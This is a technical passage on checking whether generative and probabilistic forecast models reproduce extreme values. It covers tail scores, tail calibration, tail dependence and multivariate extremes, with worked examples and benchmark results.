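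The single Gaussian fitted earlier to Student-t data with α = 3 shows why the whole curve of model quantiles against data quantiles matters. Its 95% quantile is too high (2.85 instead of 2.35), but its 99% quantile is too low (4.03 instead of 4.54), and its 99.9% quantile is about half the true value (5.35 instead of 10.2). The curve therefore lies above the diagonal at first and then falls far below it. If both distributions are power laws, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and its slope is the data's tail index divided by the model's. The slope is 0.67 if the data have α = 3 and the model has α = 4.5.

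A log–log survival plot shows the share of observations above x against x, with both axes on logarithmic scales. A power law appears as a straight line with slope −α, while an exponential or Gaussian tail curves downward more and more steeply. The vertical gap between the data's curve and the model's corresponds to the ratio of their exceedance probabilities, and the horizontal gap to the ratio of their quantiles.

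Both plots are least reliable in the extreme tail, which is the part of most interest. For a tail index of α = 3, the largest of n observations falls between 0.65 and 3.4 times the 1-in-n quantile in 95% of samples. The tenth largest falls between 0.84 and 1.28 times the 10-in-n quantile. A large departure in the last two or three points is therefore often noise. Plotting a hundred samples from the model, each the same size as the data, shows how much the end of the curve varies by chance.

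### The area between log–log curves

Laszkiewicz and colleagues turn the survival plot into a single number by adding up the horizontal gaps. If x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest of n data values and y₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest of n model samples, the number is

Area = Σ |log x₍ᵢ₎ − log y₍ᵢ₎| · log((i + 1)/i).

Despite its name, the area under the log–log plot measures the area between two curves. The weight log((i + 1)/i) is the width of a step on the logarithmic probability axis, and it is largest for the most extreme points. For 75,000 points, the weights add up to 11.2, of which the top 1% of points account for 59% and the single largest point for 6%. Dividing the area by 11.2 therefore gives a weighted average gap between the log quantiles. An area of 2.2 corresponds to quantiles that are wrong by a factor of about 1.2.

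Unlike a difference in expected shortfall, the area doesn't change if we multiply both samples by the same constant. But it doesn't show the direction of the error. Logs are also defined only for positive values, so a variable that takes both signs requires a cut-off or absolute values. Areas from samples of different sizes aren't comparable, since the total weight grows with n.

Gamage and colleagues measure the vertical gap instead. They average the absolute log ratio of the two exceedance probabilities at 20 levels from 95% to 99.9%. If the model has no samples beyond one of these levels, the ratio is zero and its log is infinite, so they add 10^−10 to both probabilities. With this change, a model with no samples beyond the 99.9% level has an absolute log ratio of about 16 there, which depends mainly on the arbitrary constant.

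### A benchmark with eight variables

The earlier Gaussian and Student-t results come from a larger test by Laszkiewicz and colleagues on data with known tails. Their eight variables had a Gaussian copula, which means they took the dependence between variables from correlated Gaussians and gave each variable its own marginal distribution. Either one or four of the marginals were mixtures of two Student-t distributions with α = 2, and the rest were Gaussians or mixtures of Gaussians. Each data set had 15,000 training points and 75,000 test points.

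They trained neural spline flows with four base distributions:

- a Gaussian
- a Student-t with one learned number of degrees of freedom for all variables (TAF, for tail-adaptive flow)
- a Student-t with a separate learned number for each variable (gTAF)
- a marginally adapted base (mTAF), which is Gaussian for variables classified as light-tailed and Student-t for the others, with restrictions on how the layers mix the two groups.

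As a reference, they also fitted a Gaussian copula directly. The results are averages over 25 fits to each of three distributions. The loss is the negative log-likelihood on test data, and the shortfall error is the absolute difference between the model's and the data's expected shortfall at the 95% level.

| Heavy marginals | Model | Loss | Shortfall error, heavy | Shortfall error, light | Area, heavy | Area, light |
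|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian base | 10.25 | 29.56 | 0.60 | 4.19 | 0.25 |
| 1 | TAF | 10.15 | 4.21 | 0.78 | 3.55 | 0.37 |
| 1 | gTAF | 10.12 | 2.67 | 1.16 | 3.24 | 0.55 |
| 1 | mTAF | 10.11 | 2.94 | 0.59 | 2.22 | 0.26 |
| 1 | Fitted copula | 9.75 | 2.22 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Gaussian base | 8.98 | 28.55 | 0.54 | 4.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | TAF | 8.69 | 4.36 | 0.89 | 4.05 | 0.42 |
| 4 | gTAF | 8.57 | 5.55 | 0.98 | 3.38 | 0.50 |
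| 4 | mTAF | 8.55 | 6.74 | 0.57 | 2.60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Fitted copula | 9.75 | 3.49 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 0.19 |

With one heavy marginal, replacing the Gaussian base with mTAF lowered the loss by only 0.14 nats, about 1%, but cut the shortfall error on the heavy marginal from 29.56 to 2.94 and left the light marginals as accurate as before. Like TAF, gTAF removed most of the error on the heavy marginal but made the light marginals less accurate. The fitted copula is only a rough reference, since its loss is higher than every flow's when four marginals are heavy.

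An error of 29.56 is too large to come only from a tail that is too light. The most extreme Student-t that the recipe allows is centred on 4 with scale 2, and its expected shortfall at the 95% level is 16.3, so a model that produced no large values at all would be wrong by about 16 at most. The Gaussian-base flow must therefore have overestimated the expected shortfall, probably because maximum likelihood stretched it to cover the outliers, as it stretched the single Gaussian. Its tail is still light further out, and the quantile–quantile plots show humps in its tails. The absolute error at one level is not enough to tell an overestimated expected shortfall from a tail that is too light.

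### Where the measures disagree

With four heavy marginals, TAF had the smallest shortfall error of the flows on those marginals, followed by gTAF and mTAF. The order reverses when these three are ranked by loss or by area. TAF and the Gaussian base have similar areas (4.05 and 4.30), although their shortfall errors differ more than sixfold.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues also classified each generated marginal as heavy or light, using their cut-off of 10 for the tail index. Their conference slides give these percentages:

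| Base | Heavy marginals recovered as heavy | Light marginals recovered as light |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.7% | 97.7% |
| TAF | 20.7% | 86.7% |
| mTAF | 100% | 97.3% |

The slides omit the setting, but the percentages are consistent with 300 marginals of each kind, which would come from 75 fits with four heavy and four light marginals each. The Gaussian base scores well on light marginals only because it makes nearly all marginals light. mTAF's perfect score on heavy marginals is partly due to its design, since the estimators and cut-off used for scoring also determined its base distribution, and its layers preserve that choice.

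The TAF result is harder to explain because all of its marginals are heavy-tailed in theory, yet the estimators classified most of them as light-tailed. The learned degrees of freedom may have risen above 10, or the estimators may have missed the heavy tails in a finite sample. Either way, TAF could still have a low shortfall error, because expected shortfall at the 95% level depends mostly on moderately large values, while the tail classification depends on values further out.

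Some of the disagreement could be noise, because expected shortfall estimates have infinite variance at α = 2. For a Student-t with scale 2, about 1 in 100 samples of 75,000 points contains a single value that moves the 95% estimate by 1 or more. At the 99.9% level, about 1 in 4 samples contains a value that moves the estimate by at least 10. The fits also varied. With one heavy marginal and a fixed data distribution, the standard deviation of the heavy shortfall error was 1.30 for gTAF and 1.41 for mTAF, so the gap between 2.67 and 2.94 is no reason to prefer gTAF.

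However, the disagreement was larger when Laszkiewicz and colleagues repeated the experiment with α = 3, where the variance is finite, so noise is not the main reason for the ranking. With one heavy marginal, the shortfall errors were 1.49 for TAF, 2.82 for gTAF, 7.36 for mTAF and 12.06 for the Gaussian base. mTAF still had the lowest loss, 10.76, compared with 10.79 for TAF. They suggest that mTAF is less flexible because its mixing layers are restricted.

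The ranking also changed with the size of the problem. With 50 variables, ten of them heavy-tailed with α = 2, gTAF had the smallest shortfall error on the heavy-tailed marginals, 1.16, compared with 3.19 for TAF and 4.20 for mTAF. But it had the largest error on the light-tailed marginals, 1.23, compared with 0.45 for the Gaussian base.

The sharpest disagreement came in the eight-variable test, when affine layers replaced the spline layers. With a Gaussian base and one heavy marginal, training failed to converge and the loss exceeded a million. Yet the shortfall error on that marginal was 8.67, less than a third of the error of the spline flow that had trained normally.

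## Scores and calibration checks on held-out extremes

Comparing two models by their average scores on only the held-out observations above a high threshold favours whichever model exaggerates extremes. Suppose a river floods on 1 day in 100. Every day, one forecaster gives a flood a probability of 1% and another gives it 100%. If only the flood days are scored, the second forecaster gets a perfect score.

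### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem with a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Each observation is normal with variance 2/3 around a mean μ, which varies from case to case with variance 1/3. The perfect forecast uses the right μ and variance. The unconditional forecast is always the standard normal distribution, and the extremist forecast is the perfect one shifted up by 2.5. In the table, the log score is the negative log density, so lower is better, and the top 5% are the observations above 1.64.

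| Forecast | Log score, all | Log score, top 5% | CRPS, all | CRPS, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist forecast scores by far the worst overall but the best on the top 5% of observations. Averaging the score over only the observations above u takes its expectation under the distribution of Y given Y > u. Because the score is proper, the best forecast is then that conditional distribution, which gives no probability to values at or below u.

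Held-out log-likelihood has the same problem when it is computed only on extremes. Suppose a density model has the right shape on both sides of the 99% quantile but puts 10% of its probability above it instead of 1%. Compared with the true density, the model scores log 10 = 2.30 nats higher on every exceedance, although it scores 0.07 nats lower per observation over all the data.

The effect also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter. Wessel and colleagues trained a model of UK winds on the CRPS multiplied by a weight that grew with the observed wind speed. On extreme winds, its CRPS was 26% better than that of a model trained on the plain CRPS. But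 it predicted extremes far too often, and its squared error in forecasting whether winds would pass the threshold was 18% worse.

### Scores that weight the tail

Weighted scores avoid the dilemma by keeping every observation and ignoring only the detail below the threshold. The threshold-weighted CRPS of a forecast with cumulative distribution function F and outcome y is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz, taken over z > u,

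where 1{y ≤ z} is one if y ≤ z and zero otherwise. This equals the ordinary CRPS after replacing every value below u with u, in the forecast and in the outcome. One can therefore estimate it for a model that produces samples but no density. With samples X₁, …, X_N and v(x) = max(x, u), the estimate is

(1/N) Σ |v(Xᵢ) − v(y)| − (1/(2N²)) ΣΣ |v(Xᵢ) − v(Xⱼ)|.

The censored likelihood does the same for the log score, using −log q(y) when y is above u and −log F(u) otherwise. A model that predicts extremes too often now scores worse on every ordinary observation. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the censored likelihood with u = 1.64 was 0.164 for the perfect forecast, 0.204 for the unconditional forecast and 2.205 for the extremist.

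Both scores are proper, so the theorem that no proper score can distinguish tails applies to them. They also don't penalize tail errors more heavily. If a model is wrong only above the threshold, its expected censored likelihood falls short of the true distribution's by exactly as much as its expected log score does, so detecting the error takes just as many test points. Censoring helps only when the models also differ in the bulk, because it removes that difference from the comparison. Lerch and colleagues found in simulations that tests based on weighted scores did not consistently detect the better forecast more often than tests based on unweighted ones.

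If the threshold u is above every observation in the test set, both scores favor the model with the lighter tail, even if that tail is wrong. The censored likelihood loss is then −log F(u) for each observation, and the twCRPS is the integral of (1 − F(z))² beyond u, so neither depends on the observed values. Suppose u is the true 1-in-10,000 level and there are 1,000 test points. About 90% of such test sets contain no exceedance, and in all of them a model that gives exceedances zero probability scores better than the true distribution. The censored likelihood is still proper, because that model's loss is infinite in the other 10%.

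Lerch and colleagues saw this effect with 100 observations from a distribution whose upper tail was that of a Student-t with α = 4. They compared a normal forecast with an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution. The mixture is the better forecast under any proper score, but as they raised the threshold, tests based on either weighted score favored it less often and the normal more often.

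Scale also matters when we average the CRPS over several variables or locations. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, point out that the same relative error raises the CRPS more where the values are larger, so an average over rain gauges mostly reflects the wettest ones. They propose a scaled version of the weighted CRPS that removes this effect in the tail; the log score doesn't have the problem.

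### Training on a weighted score

In their main experiment, Wessel and colleagues used the twCRPS as a training loss. Their models turn an ensemble of 18 physics simulations into a probability distribution for wind speed two days ahead at 124 UK weather stations. Compared with training on the plain CRPS, training on the twCRPS with the threshold u at the 90th percentile improved the twCRPS on later data by about 1.3% on average. It also worsened the plain CRPS by 3.64% for models with a truncated normal distribution and 2.85% for those with a truncated logistic.

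Training on CRPS + 20·twCRPS reduced those losses to 1.58% and 1.75%. For the truncated normal, it also kept nearly all of the gain in the tail. Averaging the distributions of a CRPS-trained and a twCRPS-trained model worked about as well, and one can change the balance between the two models without retraining. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth weight tuned by cross-validation.

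Models trained on a single station, with 21 months of forecasts, showed little improvement in the tail as measured by twCRPS. Consistent gains appeared only when the training set pooled enough stations, and gains at the 90th percentile required more stations than gains at the 80th.

### Which tail quantities have a score

Evaluators often want to rank models on one quantity, such as a quantile or expected shortfall. A quantity is elicitable if some score has its best expected value only at the quantity's true value. The mean is elicitable through squared error, and the quantile Q(p) through (1{y ≤ v} − p)(v − y), where v is the reported quantile.

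Expected shortfall is not elicitable, meaning that no score makes its true value the unique best report in expectation. Suppose A always equals 10, and B is 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. The expected shortfall at the 10% level, which is the average of the largest tenth of values, is 10 for both. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin gives 20 with probability 2.5%, 10 with probability 50%, and 0 otherwise, so the expected shortfall of the mixture is 12.5. If a suitable score existed, 10 would be the unique best report for A and for B. The expected score under the mixture is the average of the expected scores under A and B, so 10 would also be the best report for the mixture, even though its expected shortfall is 12.5.

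Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the quantile and expected shortfall together do have a score, under mild conditions. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, write out a whole family of them. When expected shortfall is positive, a simple score of this kind for a reported quantile v and expected shortfall e is

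S(v, e, y) = (1/e) · [v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − p)] + log e.

The expected value of the bracket is smallest at v = Q(p), where it equals the true ES(p). That leaves ES(p)/e + log e, which is smallest at e = ES(p).

The joint score detects the error in the earlier model B, whose tail is too heavy but whose expected shortfall at the 99% level is right. Model B's 99% quantile is 3.48 instead of 4.64, and its expected joint score is 3.03, compared with 2.94 for the true Pareto distribution. The joint score still needs plenty of data. For the earlier model A, whose tail is exponential, the gap in expected score at the 99.9% level is 0.021, which reaches two standard errors only with about 190,000 test points.

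No scoring rule always gives the true tail index a better expected score than every other report. A mixture takes the index of its heavier part, so mixing a distribution with α = 3 and any positive share of one with α = 1 gives α = 1. If such a rule existed, a report of 3 would beat a report of 1 when the share is zero. Expected scores change continuously with the share, so 3 would still beat 1 at a tiny positive share, where the right answer is 1. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that, under regularity conditions, reporting any finite number of other quantities alongside the index doesn't make such a rule possible.

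Ólafsdóttir and colleagues conclude that, despite this, scores remain useful for predicting exceedances or yearly maxima, as long as the tail index isn't the only thing of interest. The same mixing trick can change a variance without noticeably changing the score, yet people still score ordinary forecasts. No one can use a data set to distinguish two models that differ only on events too rare to appear in it.

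A Diebold–Mariano test can rank two models by computing the joint score of each on the same test points and dividing the mean difference by its standard error. The level and the score should be chosen beforehand, because different scores in the family can rank two wrong models differently. For the tail index, one can only estimate each model's value and compare it with the estimate from the data, as before.

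Tests of correctness don't rank models, so a model can pass even when a more informative one is available. Fissler and colleagues simulated 250 daily returns whose mean changed from day to day. A model that ignored the changing mean tended to pass the traditional pass/fail tests, but comparing its scores with those of a more informative model revealed the difference.

### Tail calibration

A score gives one number and doesn't reveal whether a tail is too heavy, too light or too rarely reached. Allen and colleagues check those things directly, by comparing forecasts F₁, …, F_n with outcomes y₁, …, y_n above a high threshold u. The occurrence ratio is

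(number of outcomes above u) / Σ (1 − Fᵢ(u)).

A ratio above one means the forecasts give exceedances too little probability. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 data points exceeded u and the model put 0.7% of its probability above u, so the ratio is 100/70, or 1.43.

The second part of the check concerns size. For each outcome above u, the excess probability integral transform (excess PIT) is

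zᵢ = [Fᵢ(yᵢ) − Fᵢ(u)] / [1 − Fᵢ(u)],

the forecast probability that an exceedance would be no larger than the one that occurred. If the forecast sizes are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The severity ratio at a level w is the share of exceedances with z ≤ w, which should equal w. If the data have α = 3 above u and the model has α = 3.8, an outcome of 2u has z = 0.93. The model expects 7% of exceedances to be larger than that, and 12.5% are.

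Multiplying the occurrence ratio by the severity ratio gives a combined ratio that can be plotted against w. A forecast is tail calibrated if this curve approaches the diagonal as u rises towards the upper limit of the outcomes, which ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee.

Neither ratio is enough alone when the forecast changes from case to case. A model that doubles the probability of every value above u passes the severity check but fails the occurrence check. Allen and colleagues also give an example of the opposite failure, in which each outcome is exponential with a rate drawn at random, and the forecast is exponential with a rate drawn independently from the same distribution. The occurrence ratio is one at every threshold, but large outcomes come mostly from cases with a low rate, which the forecast does not identify. At high thresholds, nearly every exceedance is therefore much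 larger than forecast, and the excess PIT values pile up at 1.

Allen and colleagues proved that the occurrence ratio is enough for one fixed distribution, such as a generative model without inputs. The probability that a value above u also exceeds a higher level is the ratio of the two exceedance probabilities, so a model that gets both probabilities right also gets the sizes of the exceedances right.

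This requires the ratio to approach one as the threshold rises, which is a much stronger condition than passing at one or two thresholds. Model A's ratio is exactly 1 at the 99% quantile and 1.006 at the 99.9% quantile, where the exponential and Pareto tails happen to cross, but it is 14.6 at the 99.99% quantile.

### European rain and record heat

Allen and colleagues applied the check to one-day-ahead rain forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, using 81,548 forecast-outcome pairs. They set thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles. They tested four forecasts: a raw 51-member physics ensemble, a smoothed version of it, and two statistical corrections trained on the CRPS. One correction used a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavy tail.

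The logistic correction had a CRPS about 1% better than the GEV's and looked well calibrated overall, but its tail was much too light. At 10 and 15 mm, the tests of occurrence and severity rejected every forecast except the GEV, with p-values of zero to numerical precision. For the GEV, the p-values at 5, 10 and 15 mm were 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence and 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity.

The GEV's results are mixed. The tests assume independent pairs, but one storm wets many stations at once, so the true p-values are probably larger. The rise from 0.00 to 0.83 may also partly reflect the drop in exceedances from around 2,400 to around 400.

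In weather forecasting, the check has since helped settle a dispute involving the forecaster's dilemma. Several studies had concluded that physics-based models predict record heat better than neural networks. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that those studies mostly compared single forecasts. A network trained on squared error estimates the average outcome, which is milder than a possible extreme, and judging forecasts only on observed records favours the less smoothed one.

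In full probability forecasts for 2022 over global land, the occurrence ratio for records three days ahead was 0.97 for the neural network WeatherNext2 and 1.48 for the raw physics ensemble. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. Statistically correcting the ensemble with a normal distribution overcorrected it, giving a ratio of 0.72. WeatherNext2 was trained on the plain CRPS, so a model can forecast tails well without a special loss, at least for temperature and at levels that a year of global data can test.

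### How many exceedances the check needs

Allen and colleagues describe the threshold as a compromise between reaching the tail and keeping enough data. The amount of data needed depends on the size of the error one wants to detect. For a fixed model and k independent exceedances, the relative standard error of the occurrence ratio is about 1/√k. Measuring the ratio to within 20%, or two standard errors, therefore takes about 100 exceedances, and measuring it to within 10% takes about 400.

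The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the usual test of severity, measures the largest distance between the observed distribution of the excess PIT values and the diagonal. With k exceedances, it rejects at the 5% level when that distance is above roughly 1.36/√k. For model A above the 99% quantile, the true distance is 0.095, so the test has about an even chance of rejecting with 200 exceedances (20,000 observations). The earlier likelihood comparison needed 600 exceedances because it is harder to show that another model is better than to show that one is wrong.

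Very few exceedances are needed to detect large errors far into the tail. With 30,000 observations, about three should exceed the true 99.99% quantile, but model A predicts 0.2. Two or more exceedances will occur 80% of the time, but the probability under model A is only 2%. So it is worth counting exceedances at a few very high levels as well as at levels with hundreds of them.

### Correcting a tail that fails

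Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, applied the check to three kinds of wind-speed model, from a simple parametric one to a conditional generative network. All three failed, so greater flexibility didn't fix the tail miscalibration. They then added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss of the parametric model, with a threshold of 12.5 m/s, about the 97.5th percentile. Tail miscalibration fell by 65%, but overall calibration error rose by 187% and CRPS worsened by 4.8%. Adding the twCRPS to the loss instead reduced tail miscalibration by 45%, raised overall calibration error by 14% and worsened CRPS by only 0.09%.

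The alternative is to adjust the trained model's forecasts without changing the model. Allen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no such method existed for tails, and *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) addresses the problem.

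## Checking extremes that occur together

A model can have the right tail for every variable and still misstate the risk. An insurer with policies in two towns loses most when both flood in the same week. How often that happens depends on how flooding in one town is related to flooding in the other, which checks on each town alone can't reveal. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (Riasat, 2026) proves that two distributions can agree exactly on every marginal and still have different dependence. For example, a pair of standard Gaussians with correlation 0.5 has the same marginals as a pair with correlation −0.5.

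### Tail dependence

Let F_X and F_Y be the cumulative distribution functions of X and Y. The chance that Y exceeds its own q-quantile, given that X exceeds its q-quantile, is

λ(q) = P(F_Y(Y) > q | F_X(X) > q).

The tail-dependence coefficient λ is the limit of λ(q) as q approaches one. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, call two variables asymptotically dependent if λ is above zero and asymptotically independent if it is zero. The formula uses only quantile levels, so replacing a Gaussian marginal with a Pareto one leaves λ unchanged.

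Two Gaussian variables have λ = 0 whenever their correlation ρ is below 1. To see why, let both be standard Gaussians. If both exceed z, their sum exceeds 2z. The sum has variance 2(1 + ρ), so

P(X > z, Y > z) ≤ P(Z > z·√(2/(1 + ρ))), where Z is a standard Gaussian.

The square root is greater than 1, and a Gaussian tail falls so fast that the right-hand side becomes a negligible fraction of P(Z > z) as z grows.

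A pair of Student-t variables behaves differently because it comes from dividing two correlated Gaussians by the same random number. When that number is close to zero, both variables become large at once. For large x, given X = x, the ratio Y/x is approximately Student-t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom, centred on ρ with scale √((1 − ρ²)/(ν + 1)). This gives the limit of P(Y > x | X = x). Raising the threshold slightly removes joint exceedances through either variable, so λ is twice that limit:

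λ = 2·P(T > √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))), where T is Student-t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom.

For ν = 3, the tail-dependence coefficient λ is 0.31 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.67 at ρ = 0.9. Even at ρ = 0 it is 0.12, whereas it is 0 for two independent Student-t variables. The covariance is zero in both cases, so a covariance check can't tell them apart. Riasat proposes comparing covariance matrices and states that tail dependence is outside the paper's scope.

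The table gives λ(q) at levels that people can observe.

| Level q | Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | Gaussian, ρ = 0.9 | Student-t, ν = 3, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 99.9% | 0.054 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 99.99% | 0.023 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

Suppose each of two rivers passes its danger level on 1 day in 10,000, and the correlation is 0.5. Both rivers pass their danger levels on the same day about once in 430,000 days under the Gaussian dependence, and about once in 32,000 days under the Student-t dependence.

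The limit alone can mislead, though. The Gaussian pair with ρ = 0.9 has λ = 0, yet at the 99.99% level it produces more joint extremes than the Student-t pair. A better test compares λ(q) between data and model at several levels. With 10,000 observations and q = 99%, 100 values of X exceed the threshold. Y should also exceed its threshold in about 33 of those cases for the Student-t pair and about 13 for the Gaussian pair with the same correlation. The standard errors are roughly 5 and 3, so this sample is large enough to distinguish the two pairs.

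Some studies of generated weather already include this check. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (Liu et al., 2025) compared pairwise extreme correlations between locations in its generated data with those in climate simulations withheld from training, and found realistic spatial dependence. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, describes a generative adversarial network that reproduced the joint extremes of wind speed and wave height but slightly underestimated negative dependence in rainfall.

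The eight-variable benchmark of Laszkiewicz and colleagues could not test for tail dependence. Its data had a Gaussian copula with correlations of 0.25 or zero, so the tail-dependence coefficient λ was zero for every pair. A good score showed that a flow could fit heavy marginals, but not that it could produce extreme values in several variables at once.

### Radius and direction

The coefficient λ describes one pair at a time. For a whole vector X, extreme value theory uses the radius R = ‖X‖ and the direction Θ = X/‖X‖. Losses of 30 and 40 have radius 50 and direction (0.6, 0.8). A vector is regularly varying with tail index α if, as u grows,

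P(R > su, Θ in B | R > u) → s^(−α) · H(B)

for s ≥ 1 and any set of directions B whose boundary has no probability under H. The right-hand side is a product, so far out the radius and the direction are independent. The radius follows a Pareto distribution, and H, the spectral measure, is the distribution of directions among extremes. If H puts its probability on the axes, the variables are extreme one at a time. If it puts probability between the axes, some of them are extreme together.

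This allows extrapolation to rarer events. If the limit holds at the 99% level, directions have the same distribution among the top 1% of observations as among the top millionth. For α = 2, multiplying all the thresholds in a joint event by 10 divides its probability by 100.

On the raw scale, if one variable has tail index 2 and another has 5, nearly every very large radius comes from the first, and H contains almost no information about the second. Engelke and colleagues therefore assume each variable has first been converted to a Pareto variable with α = 1 by replacing x with 1/(1 − F(x)). With n observations, one can estimate F from ranks, so the largest value becomes n + 1, the second largest (n + 1)/2, and so on. Ranks discard the marginal distributions, so those need a separate check.

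The limit is of little use when the variables are asymptotically independent. After this conversion, Gaussian pairs with ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9 have the same H, with all its mass on the axes, although the table shows very different rates of joint extremes. For such data, Engelke and colleagues describe a conditional extremes model, which fixes one variable at a high value and models how the others grow with it.

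### What a model must preserve

Gupta and Deo (2026), in *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence*, proved that a generator used for stress tests, in which several losses pass high thresholds at once, must preserve the limiting tail measure. This measure combines the tail index, the spectral measure and the overall rate of large radii. If the generator preserves it, the ratio of the generator's probability to the true one approaches 1 for every such joint event, and the scenarios generated within the event have the right limiting distribution. Otherwise, the generator's probability is wrong for at least one joint event. The proof assumes that losses grow in proportion to the risk factors when these are large, and that the limiting density is positive in every direction, which excludes asymptotic independence.

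A model can match every marginal tail and every pairwise coefficient and still misrepresent how often three variables are extreme together. Gupta and Deo construct two systems of three risk factors with α = 2, identical marginal tails and λ = 1/4 for every pair. When the total loss is extreme, all three factors exceed a quarter of it in 5.3% of cases in one system and 7.2% in the other. Distinguishing a model with the first value from data with the second at two standard errors takes about 680 extreme observations, or 68,000 observations in total at a 1% threshold.

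A flow's architecture can restrict the directions in which its extremes occur. In a neural spline flow with independent Student-t base coordinates, a very large radius almost always comes from a single huge base value. The spline layers leave values outside their box unchanged, so the flow acts on the huge value like a fixed matrix, and the extremes line up along finitely many directions, at most two per base coordinate. Such a flow can create tail dependence, but not a smooth spread of directions. Engelke and colleagues describe a similar restriction for generators built from ReLU units, which are piecewise linear. *Copula-Based Normalizing Flows* (2021) instead builds the dependence into the base distribution, but leaves open whether the trained flow preserves the base's tail dependence.

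Gupta and Deo's generator, SSGEN, keeps the observations with the largest radii, trains any standard generative model on their directions, and attaches an independent Pareto radius to each generated direction. They tested it on a simulated network of 20 insurers exposed to ten risk factors, with 1,000 observations, of which SSGEN used 100. They estimated a high quantile of each insurer's loss during an event with probability 0.5% in which all 20 insurers were in stress, and recorded the worst error among the insurers in each run. The median of this error across runs was about 15% for SSGEN, 25% for estimates from the few observations inside the event, and 47% for a fitted Student-t copula. The simulated data had a Pareto-like radius nearly independent of direction, which is what SSGEN assumes, so real data would be a harder test.

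### Testing the parts from samples

The radius is one number per observation, so the earlier procedure for comparing tail indices applies to it directly.

The independence of radius and direction needs a separate test. *Testing the Regular Variation Model for Multivariate Extremes* (2023) first tests whether the radius has a Pareto tail and then whether it is independent of direction. Wan and Davis (2017), in *Threshold Selection for Multivariate Heavy-Tailed Data*, use an independence test to choose the threshold. Their statistic, distance covariance, compares the gaps between pairs of radii with the gaps between the corresponding directions, and its population value is zero only under independence. According to *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* (2023), p-values averaged over subsamples should be around 0.5 above a suitable threshold and close to 0 below it. An average near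 0.5 from 30 exceedances is weak evidence of independence, because a sample that small would rarely reveal moderate dependence.

Cherkaoui and colleagues run the test separately on the data and on the model's samples, then use the higher of the two thresholds for both. They also prove that rescaling the radius of generated samples does not change the spectral measure, so rescaling cannot correct a model whose extremes point in the wrong directions.

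The last step is to compare the directions above the threshold. Comparing their averages is not enough. Suppose one model puts half of its extremes at direction (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), while another puts all of them at (0.71, 0.71). The average direction is the same, but the two variables are never extreme together in the first model and always are in the second. Comparing the shares of extremes that fall in chosen regions, such as "all three factors above a quarter", would reveal the difference.

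A more practical test is to condition on one variable being extreme and check the distribution of another. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (Gupta and Deo, 2026) examines the loss on one portfolio when the loss on an overlapping portfolio exceeds its 99% quantile. With 1,000 observations in ten dimensions, the largest gap from the true cumulative distribution of this conditional loss averaged 0.058 for SSGEN, 0.151 for a fitted multivariate Student-t and 0.270 for the raw observations, only about ten of which met the condition. The true distribution came from a million simulated points. With real data, the only reference would be those ten or so observations, which are too few to measure a gap of 0.058.

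### Many dimensions and random projections

With 412 variables there are 84,666 pairs and 11.6 million triples, so even a perfect model would fail thousands of pairwise checks by chance. The spectral measure, which is the distribution of the extremes' directions, is even harder to check. Gupta and Deo cite a general bound for densities with two derivatives, under which the error in estimating this distribution from k extremes in d dimensions shrinks like k^(−2/(d+3)). Halving the error takes 8 times as many extremes when d = 3, about 90 times as many when d = 10, and more than 2^207 times as many when d = 412, so estimation is infeasible unless the directions have a simpler structure. The choice of threshold also matters more in high dimensions. In preliminary tests with 20 dimensions, SSGEN's error in expected shortfall at the 95% level was 6.7% when it trained on the top 20% of observations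 and 23.3% when it trained on the top 10%.

One way around this is to draw a vector of random weights, compute the weighted sum of the variables for each observation and each model sample, compare the two sets of sums with one-dimensional checks, and repeat with new weights. Two distributions are identical if all such projections agree, and each projection uses the whole sample. Gupta and Deo apply the same idea to the directions alone, to monitor training.

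### The 412-dimensional weather test

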